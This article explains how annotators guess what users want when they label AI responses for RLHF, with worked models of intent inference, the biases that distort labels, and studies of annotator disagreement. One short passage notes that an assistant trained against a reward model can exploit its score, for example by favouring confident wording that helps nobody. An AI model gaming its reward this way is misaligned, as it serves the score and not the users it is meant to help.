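# How annotators judge what users want when they label AI responses, and the biases that distort their labels

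## What does a preference label record?

A preference label records that a person judged one response to a prompt better than another. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models on these labels, most prominently through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for producing the kind of response people chose. The labels come from annotators, usually contractors or crowd workers whom the developer hires through a data company or a freelance platform. Most of the prompts come from users, who had their own reasons for asking. An annotator has to judge how well a response would serve that user, often from little more than the wording of the prompt.

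Annotators make random mistakes, but these tend to cancel out over many labels. Cognitive biases are harder to deal with because they are systematic departures of judgement from a stated standard. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a model trained on biased labels can reproduce the bias or amplify it. Following one label through training shows how that could happen.

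### From one comparison to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a family of models, from its language model GPT-3. Annotators first wrote sample answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The researchers then took prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI's models, along with some that annotators had written, and generated four to nine responses to each. An annotator rated every response from 1 to 7 and then ranked the whole set from best to worst. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four responses gave up to six labels and a ranking of nine gave up to thirty-six.

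The label used in training leaves out much of what the annotator thought. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged annotators to mark ties in the labelling interface when two responses were about equally good, but dropped the ties before training. The strength of a preference is often lost too. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes early work that let annotators grade their preference on an eight-point scale and then reduced the grade to a binary signal. He also points out that the chosen response need not be good, since the annotator only preferred it to the alternatives on the screen, which may all have been wrong.

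In the next step, Ouyang and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, which scores responses. They modified a smaller version of GPT-3 to output a single number for any prompt and response, then trained it on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts until it tended to give the chosen response in a pair the higher number. In the last step, the assistant wrote responses to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a learning algorithm adjusted the assistant towards responses that scored well. A penalty for drifting too far from its earlier version limited how much the assistant could exploit the score.

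In that last step, the reward model scored the responses instead of annotators. If annotators had favoured confident wording, for example, and the reward model had learned that preference, it would have rewarded confident wording whether or not it helped anyone.

The method worked very well as judged by the annotators. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with a hundredth of the parameters to full-size GPT-3. But annotators supplied both the training signal and the main test, so a habit they all shared would have raised the models' scores instead of showing up as an error.

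### The formula that links scores to choices

Fitting a reward model takes a rule that says how often people will choose the higher-scoring response. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model. With r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two responses, it reads

P(A chosen over B) = σ(β[r(A) − r(B)]), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, annotators have a 50% chance of choosing either. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably annotators pick the higher-scoring response. If A scores one point more than B, they choose A 73% of the time when β = 1 and 88% when β = 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that a β of zero describes someone who picks at random, and a very large β describes someone who always finds the better option.

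In training, researchers know the choices and use the formula to find scores that make those choices probable. Each label adds a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), with β left at 1. The penalty is about 0.31 if the reward model already scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 if it scores the chosen response one point lower. A label that contradicts the current scores also has more influence on them than one that confirms them, whether the annotator noticed something the reward model had missed or made a mistake.

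β itself cannot be read off the labels. Double every score and halve β, and the formula gives exactly the same probabilities. The survey accordingly notes that estimating β requires some reward function already known, to calibrate against. In practical terms, a batch of labels that splits 73 to 27 could come from careful annotators comparing two similar responses or from careless ones comparing two very different responses.

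The formula also assumes that each response has a single underlying score and that annotators' errors are random. The first assumption is doubtful if two annotators read the same prompt as two different requests. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives a version of the second assumption from which the formula follows: each annotator's error on each response is an independent draw from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, with the same spread for everybody.

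Random errors of this kind average out as labels accumulate, but a shared bias does not. If all annotators unknowingly add half a point to the longer of two responses, their choices still follow the formula, with a score equal to quality plus half a point for the longer response. The reward model will recover that score, and more labels will make its estimate more precise but no closer to quality. Horter and colleagues similarly criticize the usual practice of fixing β at one value, because it treats every departure from the true score as uniform noise.

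### Who the annotators were

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI to provide the human feedback for InstructGPT. To screen candidates, the researchers checked how often each one agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how to rank responses, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on both. They also graded the candidates' answers to sensitive prompts and asked which topics or cultural groups each felt able to judge. Of the 19 annotators who later answered a voluntary survey, about half described themselves as Southeast Asian and roughly three quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, followed by American. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the group was clearly not representative of the people who would use the models.

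The screened annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, held out from training and hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed on 77.3%, so the screening did not produce higher agreement between annotators. Agreement in this range is not limited to hired annotators, since the researchers on an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

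The 72.6% figure measures how often annotators agreed with each other, which is different from how often their labels were right. If all comparisons were equally hard and annotators erred independently, that rate would imply that each annotator picked the higher-scoring response about 84% of the time. If they shared a bias, their accuracy could be much lower, since people who make the same mistake agree with each other. To save money, the researchers had most training comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

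### Human labels beside newer training signals

Since InstructGPT, human preference labels have become one training signal among several. *RubricHub* (2026) describes how early methods relied mainly on human comparisons, and how developers then added rewards that a program can verify, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. Those rewards need no annotator, but they only work where a task has a clear right answer. For open-ended requests, researchers have recently turned to rubrics, which break the quality of a response into explicit criteria. An LLM judge (a language model doing the job of a human annotator) assesses each criterion, and the results add up to a score. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), this approach depends heavily on how good the judge is.

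Comparisons remain central for open-ended tasks. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where answers cannot be verified, but cites reports that rubrics did better for instruction-following. A language model can also make the comparisons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) cites early studies in which such AI feedback matched or beat human feedback on benchmarks, at much lower cost.

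People still influence this process. They write the principles that the judging model applies, and some researchers train rubric generators on preference data, so a bias in the original comparisons can carry over into the rubrics.

Leading developers still pay people to compare responses. Anthropic states in the system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data for reinforcement learning as part of the training data, which may also include chats that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The summary does not give the number of labels or describe the people who made them.

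Anthropic is not unusual in this. According to Lambert, the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Cost may be part of the reason, since he puts even a smaller contract for such data at around $500,000. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2025) found that "data labor" was one of the areas where developers across the industry stayed opaque from one round of scoring to the next. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that in the following round the average score fell well below the previous year's, to 40 out of 100. Outside researchers must therefore study annotators through public datasets, older disclosures and their own experiments. They can only infer that their findings apply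 to the labels inside a current commercial model, and nobody outside the company can check that inference.

### What would make a label wrong?

A label can be biased or mistaken only if there is something it should have matched. Coyne, of the University of Toronto, argues that developers rarely say what that standard is, and distinguishes three accounts of what annotators are for.

On the first account, annotators extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should choose as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a label they disagree with. On the second, annotators provide evidence. They may know something the designers don't about the facts or about what a community thinks, so it would be irrational to ignore them merely because they disagree. On the third, annotators have authority because of who they are, somewhat like a small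 legislature for the wider public. Their choice gives the developer a reason to act even if it doesn't prove that any claim is true. Coyne concedes that a lone annotator has no such authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by their choice.

The standard of error changes with the account:

| Account | What makes a label wrong | Suitable check | Coyne's example |
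|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have chosen the other response | Labels by the designers themselves | Should the tone be excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about facts | The facts favour the other response | Agreement among knowledgeable annotators | Is this medication dosage correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | It misreports what the community thinks | How well the annotators represent or know the community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? |
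| Authority | No outside standard exists, though the choice must stay within reason | A random, representative choice of annotators | Should the model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? |

Disagreement also means something different in each row. Suppose ten annotators split six to four. If a designer wants labels that extend their own taste, or that reflect the truth about a dosage, the four minority labels are probably noise. If the designer wants to know what a community finds offensive, the split is the result they need, and recording only the majority's choice discards it.

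Coyne places InstructGPT under extension, which matches Ouyang and colleagues' own statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The instructions told annotators to make sure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, but Coyne argues that an annotator could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, a personal sense of those words or the community's. He suspects that the labels reflect a mixture of all three, which may partly explain low agreement in the field. All 19 annotators who answered the survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. That does not refute Coyne, since people can each be sure of an instruction and still understand it differently, but his explanation remains a conjecture until someone varies the instructions and measures the effect.

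For helpfulness, Coyne leans towards extension, because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products talk to customers. He also allows that designers may want annotators to track a standard independent of the designers' own judgment, in which case labels should be judged by that standard. InstructGPT looks like such a case, because its instructions defined a helpful output partly as one that follows the user's intention. A helpfulness label is then wrong if the annotator misjudged what the user wanted, even if the designers and every other annotator would have chosen the same way. Neither the designers' own labels nor an agreement rate directly tests for this error, and the user, the only person who could settle the question, normally never sees the responses being compared.

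## How does an annotator work out what the user wanted?

Suppose a user types "Explain recursion". In recursion, a procedure solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of the same problem. One response compares it to Russian dolls, and another defines it formally and discusses how a computer keeps track of the calls. To choose between them, the annotator guesses from the prompt what kind of person wrote it and why. The user might be a student in a first programming course or an experienced programmer checking a definition. The annotator then judges each response by how well it would serve the user they have in mind. People make such guesses so routinely in conversation that an annotator may not notice making one.

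Prompts often contain little evidence of what the user wanted. Half of the prompts that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's reward model were at most 64 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the median general-knowledge question had 18. About a quarter of the training prompts contained explicit constraints on the answer, not counting safety constraints.

### What annotators are told

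OpenAI published an excerpt from the instructions that annotators followed in InstructGPT's final evaluations. According to the excerpt, users may state a task outright, show it through examples or begin the text they want. If the prompt is "There once was a wise frog named Julius", the annotator can assume that the user wants the rest of the story. OpenAI's examples of helpfulness include "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it". Annotators also had to remember that users live in different countries and not assume that "football" means American football.

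The same instructions tell annotators not to reward a response for assuming extra context unless the task implies it. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a polite reply to an email. The model shouldn't write that the user can't make it this time but is free next weekend, because the user didn't mention either. If the user asks for a letter to Socrates, however, the model can safely invent context.

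These two rules are hard to apply together because any interpretation of what a user meant to ask assumes some context. If a response to "Explain recursion" opens with "Since you're new to programming", its assumption about the user is obvious. An annotator is less likely to notice the same assumption in a response that is written for beginners without saying so.

If a prompt was too confusing, annotators were supposed to favour a response that asked for clarification. For borderline cases, where the user's wishes are hardest to infer, OpenAI suggested that annotators consider which response they would rather receive from an assistant.

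OpenAI changed the instructions during the project, so the excerpt is only a rough guide to how annotators produced the training labels. One known difference is that annotators treated helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion when labeling the training data, but usually ranked it below truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Guesses about intent therefore probably mattered more in the labels that trained the reward model than in the final evaluations.

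Annotators marked the intent behind 7.9% of the test prompts as unclear, and a similar share of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. Both figures count only the prompts where an annotator noticed a problem. One of OpenAI's fictional but realistic sample prompts, "start with where", is obviously unclear. The ambiguity is harder to notice in another, which asks how to take the derivative of the sine function. One student might want the answer and another the proof, and an annotator who assumed the wrong one would have had no reason to mark the intent as unclear.

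For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to imagine they had sent the prompt themselves and to rate each response from 1 to 5 by how happy they would personally be to receive it. The workers could use whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers had built the prompts from news articles, Amazon product listings and the titles of wikiHow guides, so there was no real user whose wishes the workers could misread.

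This spares annotators from guessing what somebody else wants, but their ratings then reflect their own needs, which are a good guide to users' needs only if the two groups are similar. The approach is also awkward when a prompt names an audience. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a summary suitable for a second-grade student. An adult annotator might prefer a summary written for adults, so the approach works here only if the annotator imagines being someone who wants a child's version.

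### Why not stick to the wording?

Developers could avoid much of this guesswork by telling annotators to reward whatever the prompt literally asks for, though people don't always want machines to take them literally. Horter and colleagues cite their own 2026 paper from a conference on human-robot interaction, *Should Robots Comply with Our Instructions or Intentions?*, for the finding that under some circumstances people prefer machines to follow the intent behind an instruction over its wording. In other cases, people may prefer to be taken at their word. Even when they want a machine to follow their intent, an annotator reading the prompt later may not be able to tell what that intent was.

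Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) also give a theoretical argument for looking past the wording. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, they show that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But the robot does worse if it has the wrong model of what the person cares about or how rational they are. Milli and colleagues suggest that robots decide intelligently when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

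OpenAI's instructions come close to this compromise, since annotators look for what the user meant but avoid adding context of their own. The result also suggests that inferring intent can improve on a literal reading when an annotator understands users well, but that an annotator with a badly mistaken picture of them might do better to stick to the words.

### A model of the guess

The guess becomes easier to analyse as a weighted average. Let p(i) be the probability that the annotator gives to an intent i after reading the prompt, and let u(R, i) be the value of response R to a user with that intent. The annotator's estimate of the response's value is

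V(R) = Σ p(i) × u(R, i),

where the sum runs over every intent the annotator considers. These estimates take the place of the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

For "Explain recursion", suppose that the user is either a novice or an expert. A plain answer is worth 2 points more than a technical one to a novice and 3 points less to an expert. If q is the probability that the user is a novice, then

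V(plain) − V(technical) = 2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3.

The difference is zero at q = 0.6. Above that, the annotator should favour the plain answer, and below it, the technical one. The threshold is higher than one half because the wrong answer is worse for an expert than for a novice.

Two annotators may agree completely about what novices and experts need but disagree about how likely the user is to be a novice. If one thinks the chance is 70% and the other thinks it is 50%, the expected difference is +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. With β = 1, they choose the plain answer 62% and 38% of the time, respectively. A novice choosing for themselves would pick it 88% of the time, and an expert about 5%. Even if the first annotator is right that 70% of the people who send this prompt are novices, the label will often be wrong for the experts among them.

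The two annotators might disagree about q only because they have different hunches about who writes short prompts. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user is a novice equal the odds before reading the prompt multiplied by how many times likelier a novice is than an expert to write it. Starting from even odds, an annotator who thinks novices are about 2.3 times as likely as experts to type just "Explain recursion" reaches q = 0.7, while one who thinks both groups are equally likely to type it stays at 0.5. If the user had added "I've never programmed before", both annotators would have put q close to 1.

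These two annotators would disagree more often if they were more careful. At β = 1 they would give the same label about 47% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. At β = 4 each follows their own estimate much more reliably, so one chooses the plain answer 88% of the time and the other 12%, and their agreement falls to 21%. They have the same tastes but imagine different users, so making fewer random mistakes leads them to contradict each other more often.

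Annotators can also go wrong by considering only the most likely user. At q = 0.55, the user is more likely to be a novice, and an annotator who considers only the novice will choose the plain answer 88% of the time. But the weighted average slightly favours the technical answer (5 × 0.55 − 3 = −0.25), so an annotator who considers both users would choose the plain answer only 44% of the time.

A response that asks about the user's experience could beat both answers. Suppose the right answer is worth 2 points to a novice and 3 to an expert, and the wrong one is worth nothing to either. At q = 0.6, the plain and technical answers each have an expected value of 1.2. Asking first and then giving the right answer has an expected value of 2.4 minus a penalty for the delay, so it is the best option if that penalty is less than 1.2 points. But an annotator who sees only the question has to imagine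 the answer that would follow in order to give the question credit for it.

If annotators answer for themselves, as Hosking and colleagues asked them to, q no longer matters. Novice annotators choose the plain answer 88% of the time and experts 5%, whoever sent the prompt. A pool that is 70% novices will choose it 63% of the time, close to the 62% from an annotator who correctly estimates that 70% of users are novices. If only 20% of the annotators are novices, the figure drops to 21%, although the users haven't changed. Developers who use first-person instructions therefore need annotators who resemble their users. If they ask about the user's intent instead, the annotators need to understand people unlike themselves.

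The model can be useful even if annotators don't do any of this arithmetic. Its assumption that they think of every relevant intent is a bigger simplification. For example, the user might be a teacher looking for an explanation to read aloud in class. An annotator who never considers that possibility has in effect given it a probability of zero, and reading both responses more carefully won't correct that mistake.

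### What psychology predicts about the errors

Research in philosophy and psychology on how people read one another's intentions suggests several ways annotators could go wrong, but applying it to preference labels is an inference. A direct test would record what the user wanted and what the annotator assumed, along with the label. The InstructGPT data tables don't contain this information, and Hosking and colleagues' prompts didn't come from real users. Horter and colleagues trained reward models on simulated biased labels, but the smaller of their two datasets covers errors such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, which concern the question rather than the person asking it.

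**Reading too much into a short prompt.** In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice explained how people can communicate more than they literally say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating, which means roughly that the speaker gives as much information as needed and no more, tries to say what is true, stays relevant and is clear. If the literal meaning of a remark doesn't fit that assumption, listeners look for another meaning that does. Grice called this implied meaning a conversational implicature.

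One of Hosking and colleagues' prompts was "Can you tell me how to make sloe gin?" Literally, this is a yes-or-no question about the chatbot's abilities. But a cooperative speaker is unlikely to want only a yes or no, so the annotator concludes that a good response contains a recipe. Annotators can also apply this reasoning to what a user leaves out. An expert who wanted a formal treatment of recursion would presumably have asked for one, so a user who simply asks about recursion seems more likely to be a novice.

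That last step is risky because it relies on users choosing their words as carefully as Grice's speakers do. People used to search engines may type two words no matter what kind of answer they want. If so, annotators will tend to set q too high for short prompts and favour answers that are too simple for the experts who write them.

Hosking and colleagues used Grice's principles to choose which errors annotators should look for in the responses. Repetition, for instance, breaks the rule against saying more than is needed. Using the principles this way doesn't test how annotators interpret the prompts. To test that, researchers could have novices and experts write short prompts and see how well annotators can tell which group wrote each one.

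Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others theory of mind, a term David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced in 1978. An annotator needs this ability to see that a user may not know or want what the annotator does. Adults have it but don't always use it fully. An annotator who doesn't use it will judge a response by their own knowledge and wishes, even when told to consider the user's.

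In their 2004 paper *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Nicholas Epley, Boaz Keysar and colleagues proposed that people start from their own view of a situation and adjust it until they reach a plausible estimate of the other person's view, so they often stop too early. Participants in their experiments took longer to say that someone else would see something differently than to say that the person would see it the same way. Time pressure made their judgements more self-centred, and rewards for accuracy made them less so.

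In the recursion example, suppose the evidence supports q = 0.8 but the annotator is an expert. The annotator starts from their own case, where q would be 0, and adjusts only 70% of the way to 0.8, which gives 0.56. This is just under the threshold, so they choose the plain answer 45% of the time, compared with 73% if they had adjusted fully. If Epley and colleagues' results carry over to labelling, hurried annotators should more often choose the responses they would want for themselves. Researchers could test this by varying the time limit and comparing the labels with both the annotators' and the users' preferences.

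**Assuming that users are similar.** Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House described a related tendency in *The "False Consensus Effect"* in 1977. In one experiment, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought their own choice was the more common one. Those who agreed estimated that a little over 60% of their fellow students would also agree, while those who refused estimated that only about a third would agree.

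An annotator with this bias will overestimate how many users share their background and tastes. Annotators who resemble each other will share the error, so agreement rates won't reveal it. InstructGPT's mostly young annotators, for instance, might have shared mistaken assumptions about what older users wanted.

Treating oneself as evidence about others can sometimes be reasonable. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a person who knows nothing else about a group should take their own choice into account, since it is a sample of one. If every possible share of novices among users seems equally likely at first, an annotator who is a novice should raise their estimate of that share from one half to two thirds, and an expert should lower it to one third. Those estimates fall on opposite sides of the 0.6 threshold, so two annotators could both reason correctly and still favour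 different answers.

But people seem to rely on their own responses more than this argument justifies. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people kept relying too heavily on them even after learning about the bias and getting feedback on what others had said. If annotators do the same, warning them in the instructions probably won't be enough, and developers would do better to give them specific information about the users.

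Another problem is that people can forget what it is like not to know something. Colin Camerer, George Loewenstein and Martin Weber named this problem in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They showed some participants the actual earnings of several companies and asked them to predict what less informed people had forecast. Their predictions leaned towards the actual earnings, although participants had a financial reason to ignore those figures. Trading in an experimental market reduced the bias by about half.

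The curse of knowledge can distort a label even if the annotator is right about who the user is. An expert may know that a novice is asking and still overestimate how much of a technical answer they would understand. Comparing two responses could make this worse, because an annotator who reads the plain answer first may then find the technical one easier to follow, while the user would normally receive only one.

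Suppose an expert annotator correctly puts the chance that the user is a novice at 0.8 but thinks a novice would gain only half a point from the plain answer, instead of 2. The expected difference is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2, so the annotator chooses the plain answer 45% of the time. The annotator who adjusted too little from their own case reached the same figure for a different reason.

An experiment could separate the two errors by telling both annotators that the user is a novice. The annotator who had misjudged who was asking would then choose the plain answer 88% of the time, as a novice would, while the one who had misjudged what novices understand would choose it only 62% of the time. Describing the user in the instructions should therefore correct mistakes about who the user is, but to find out what novices understand, a developer would need to give the responses to novices.

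## How often do annotators disagree with each other, or with the user, about what was wanted?

If annotators disagree because they imagine different users, describing the user should bring their labels closer together. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contextualized Evaluations*, after first checking how often prompts leave such a description out. They sampled 3,580 queries from five collections used to compare language models and had GPT-4o sort them by what they left unsaid. A query could fall into several categories. About 76% were open-ended, meaning they allowed many detailed answers, like "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?" About 19% were subjective, and 18% were incomplete, like "What is the best team in the league?" Only 2% were ambiguous in the narrow sense of having several possible meanings, like "What is a transformer?"

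So an annotator will usually understand every word of a prompt but may not know which of several good answers the user would prefer. That may partly explain why InstructGPT's annotators marked so few prompts as unclear, though they were reading different prompts. But an open-ended query doesn't always cause this problem, since one good summary may suit nearly everyone who asks for it.

### Giving annotators the missing context

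For their experiment, Malaviya and colleagues kept the 1,881 queries that three language models all classified as needing more context. The models generated an average of about nine follow-up questions per query, along with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", the context might be that the user has hypertension. A group of 251 crowd workers checked a sample and considered about 76% of the follow-up questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic.

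Other annotators then compared responses from three pairs of models under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the query and the responses. In the second, they also saw one set of answers to the follow-up questions. In the third, the models had seen those answers too and could tailor their responses to them. For each pair and condition, three annotators judged each of 100 examples, giving 2,700 ratings in all.

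Without context, between 66% and 71% of annotators' choices matched the majority choice for the same example, depending on the pair of models. The range rose to 71–75% with context at the judging stage and 74–76% with context at both stages. Malaviya and colleagues put the improvement at roughly 3 to 5 points for people and 3 to 10 for LLM judges. The individual gains for people ranged from 2.7 to 8.7 points, and only the largest was statistically significant.

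These percentages make agreement look stronger than it was. With three annotators and two responses, at least two annotators must agree, so people choosing at random would score 75% on average. If they could also choose a tie, they would score 63%. Scores around 70% therefore suggest that annotators agreed little more than chance would predict, and agreement wasn't much higher with the added context. They agreed more, between 77% and 83%, on examples where one response met more of the follow-up conditions than the other. Knowing about the user helps annotators choose when one response suits that user better, but if both suit the user equally well, they have only their own tastes to go on.

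Context also changed which model won, although people and LLM judges reacted differently. Without context, annotators preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, and the remaining comparisons were ties. Gemini still won, by 51% to 41%, when only the annotators were given the context. When the models were given it too, GPT-4o won by 53% to 33%, and annotators also reversed their ranking of Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large. Because the models' responses were different in that condition, the reversals may show which model adapts better to a user, and don't prove that annotators had misjudged the original responses.

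LLM judges, by contrast, reversed their ranking of all three model pairs when judging unchanged responses, although one pair had been almost tied. They first preferred Gemini to GPT-4o by 53% to 39%, then GPT-4o to Gemini by 54% to 46%. People's judgements of unchanged responses did shift in one case, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over Llama 3.1 405B shrinking from 21 points to 9.

In their written explanations, both people and LLM judges cited style, formatting, length and other surface features less often when they had context, by 5 to 7 percentage points. This fits the idea that people rely on surface features when they don't know what the user needs. But in the context-aware task, annotators also had to check whether each response met each follow-up condition before they chose. That checklist could have drawn their attention to content and made them more consistent, even if knowing about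 the user had no effect. Separating the two effects would take another test in which annotators read about the user but skip the checklist.

Models also have to guess who is asking. Malaviya and colleagues had GPT-4o answer queries without context, then had an LLM judge rate how relevant the answers would be to different kinds of people. The judge rated the answers as more relevant to people with a basic understanding of the topic than to experts, and more relevant to Western and higher-income users than to others. Human ratings correlated moderately with the judge's on age and culture but only weakly on income, so the income finding is especially tentative.

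### What annotators disagree about

Context can only remove disagreements that come from not knowing the user. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for other causes of disagreement in the individual labels behind two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses, each labeled by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers inferred preferences from the differences in score.

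Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different ones and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Some annotators strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2. The original HelpSteer2 release leaves out some of this disagreement because its creators removed examples where it was high.

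To find the causes, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column of the table below gives what annotators plausibly differed over. It adds to the original taxonomy, which groups the causes under task, style, refusals and errors.

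| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | What annotators differed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% | Intent: which task the user meant |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Intent: how much the user already knows |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% | Intent or taste |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Intent or taste |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Values |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Values |
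| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Values or taste |
| Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% | Whether the model could do the task |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Facts, or how much a mistake matters |

With a sample of only 50, a measured share of 20% could easily be 10% or 30% in the full dataset. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes, with a kappa of about 0.59.

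Some disagreements are clearly about intent. One user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a type of database software. One response described itself as a server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Another user had overheard the term "Schrodinger's cat" and asked what it was. The responses explained it at different levels, so annotators had to guess what the user already knew to choose between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues classify complexity as style, but their definition refers to responses that cater to users with different backgrounds and goals.

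Verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement, but it is harder to tell whether these disagreements are about what the user wanted or about the annotators' own tastes. When a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response was 356 words long and the other was 53. An annotator might choose the short one because they dislike long answers, or because they think somebody asking that question wants a quick tip. The label would be the same either way. The researchers had only the prompts, responses and labels, so they couldn't tell what an annotator had in mind.

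The table therefore gives a range for how often annotators disagree about what the user wanted. The low end counts only underspecified tasks, which account for about a fifth of the diverging pairs, or roughly 5% to 8% of all pairs in the two datasets. The share would be much larger if most disagreements about length and format came from different views of what the user needed.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error, and that more than 75% involve factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts. That is a good reason not to treat the minority's labels as random noise, but those labels could still be wrong about what the user wanted. If the person buying a necklace wanted a quick tip, the annotators who chose the 356-word response misjudged that person, even if their reasons were sensible.

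### What agreement leaves open

All the rates above measure how often annotators disagree with each other, not how often they misjudge what the user wanted, but disagreement puts a lower limit on error. If the user would have preferred one of the two responses in each comparison, then exactly one annotator is wrong whenever two annotators choose differently. Two annotators who disagree on a share d of comparisons therefore have an average error rate of at least d/2. Their average could be as high as 1 − d/2, because they may both be wrong whenever they agree.

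InstructGPT's annotators disagreed on 27.4% of comparisons. If each comparison had one response that the user would have preferred, their average error was between 13.7% and 86.3%. An error rate near the top of that range is hard to believe, but it is consistent with the agreement rate. Agreement in Malaviya and colleagues' results doesn't establish accuracy either. They gave every annotator the same invented user, so higher agreement meant that annotators had a more similar picture of the user, but there was no real person to confirm that the picture was accurate.

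Asking annotators explicitly about the user doesn't guarantee agreement either. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read 175 pairs of whole dialogues and chose which system the user would find more satisfying, or said that the two were about the same. The two annotators for each pair agreed only 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.19. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 65.1%. Annotators agreed somewhat more often with LLM judges than with each other, 59.0% of the time with ties included.

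Measuring annotators' error requires an answer from the user, who has normally left by the time anyone labels the responses. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 draw mostly on requests from real people, who knew what they meant when they wrote them. To use that knowledge, a developer would have to show the user both responses while the need was still fresh, record their choice, and give the same pair to annotators who couldn't see that choice. The error rate would be the fraction of annotators who chose differently. This would interrupt the user and require permission to share the conversation, so researchers often look for a substitute.

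### Substitutes for the missing user

One substitute is the user's next message. In *Beyond Turing* (2019), which predates RLHF assistants, Eskenazi, Mehri and colleagues tested how much that message changes a judgement. They took 30 exchanges from each of four datasets, including records of automated services for bus times and restaurants. Four of the researchers rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied the user would be with a reply, first after seeing only the conversation up to that point, then after seeing the user's next message.

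Annotators agreed more in all four datasets after seeing the next message. For the bus service, Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two annotators, rose from 0.36 to 0.62. For the two datasets of ordinary conversation, it rose but stayed low, at 0.29 and 0.35. The annotators' original score was higher than their later score in 35.0% of cases and lower in 18.6%. If the later scores are taken as correct, judging a reply without the next message made the systems look better than they were.

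In one of their examples, a speaker asked how hard a climb was and got a detailed, relevant answer. The annotators rated the answer 5, then lowered the rating to 3 when the next message changed the subject to "What did you do last week?" In the other, the bus service responded to an unclear answer with what seemed to be a misplaced example of how to phrase a request. The annotators rated this response 2, then raised the rating to 5 when the user replied with a street name.

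These figures come closer to measuring error than an agreement rate does, but they still don't measure it, because the users never gave a rating. The same annotators inferred satisfaction both times, and a user who changes the subject may have been happy with the answer. Some scores would also have changed on a second reading without any new information.

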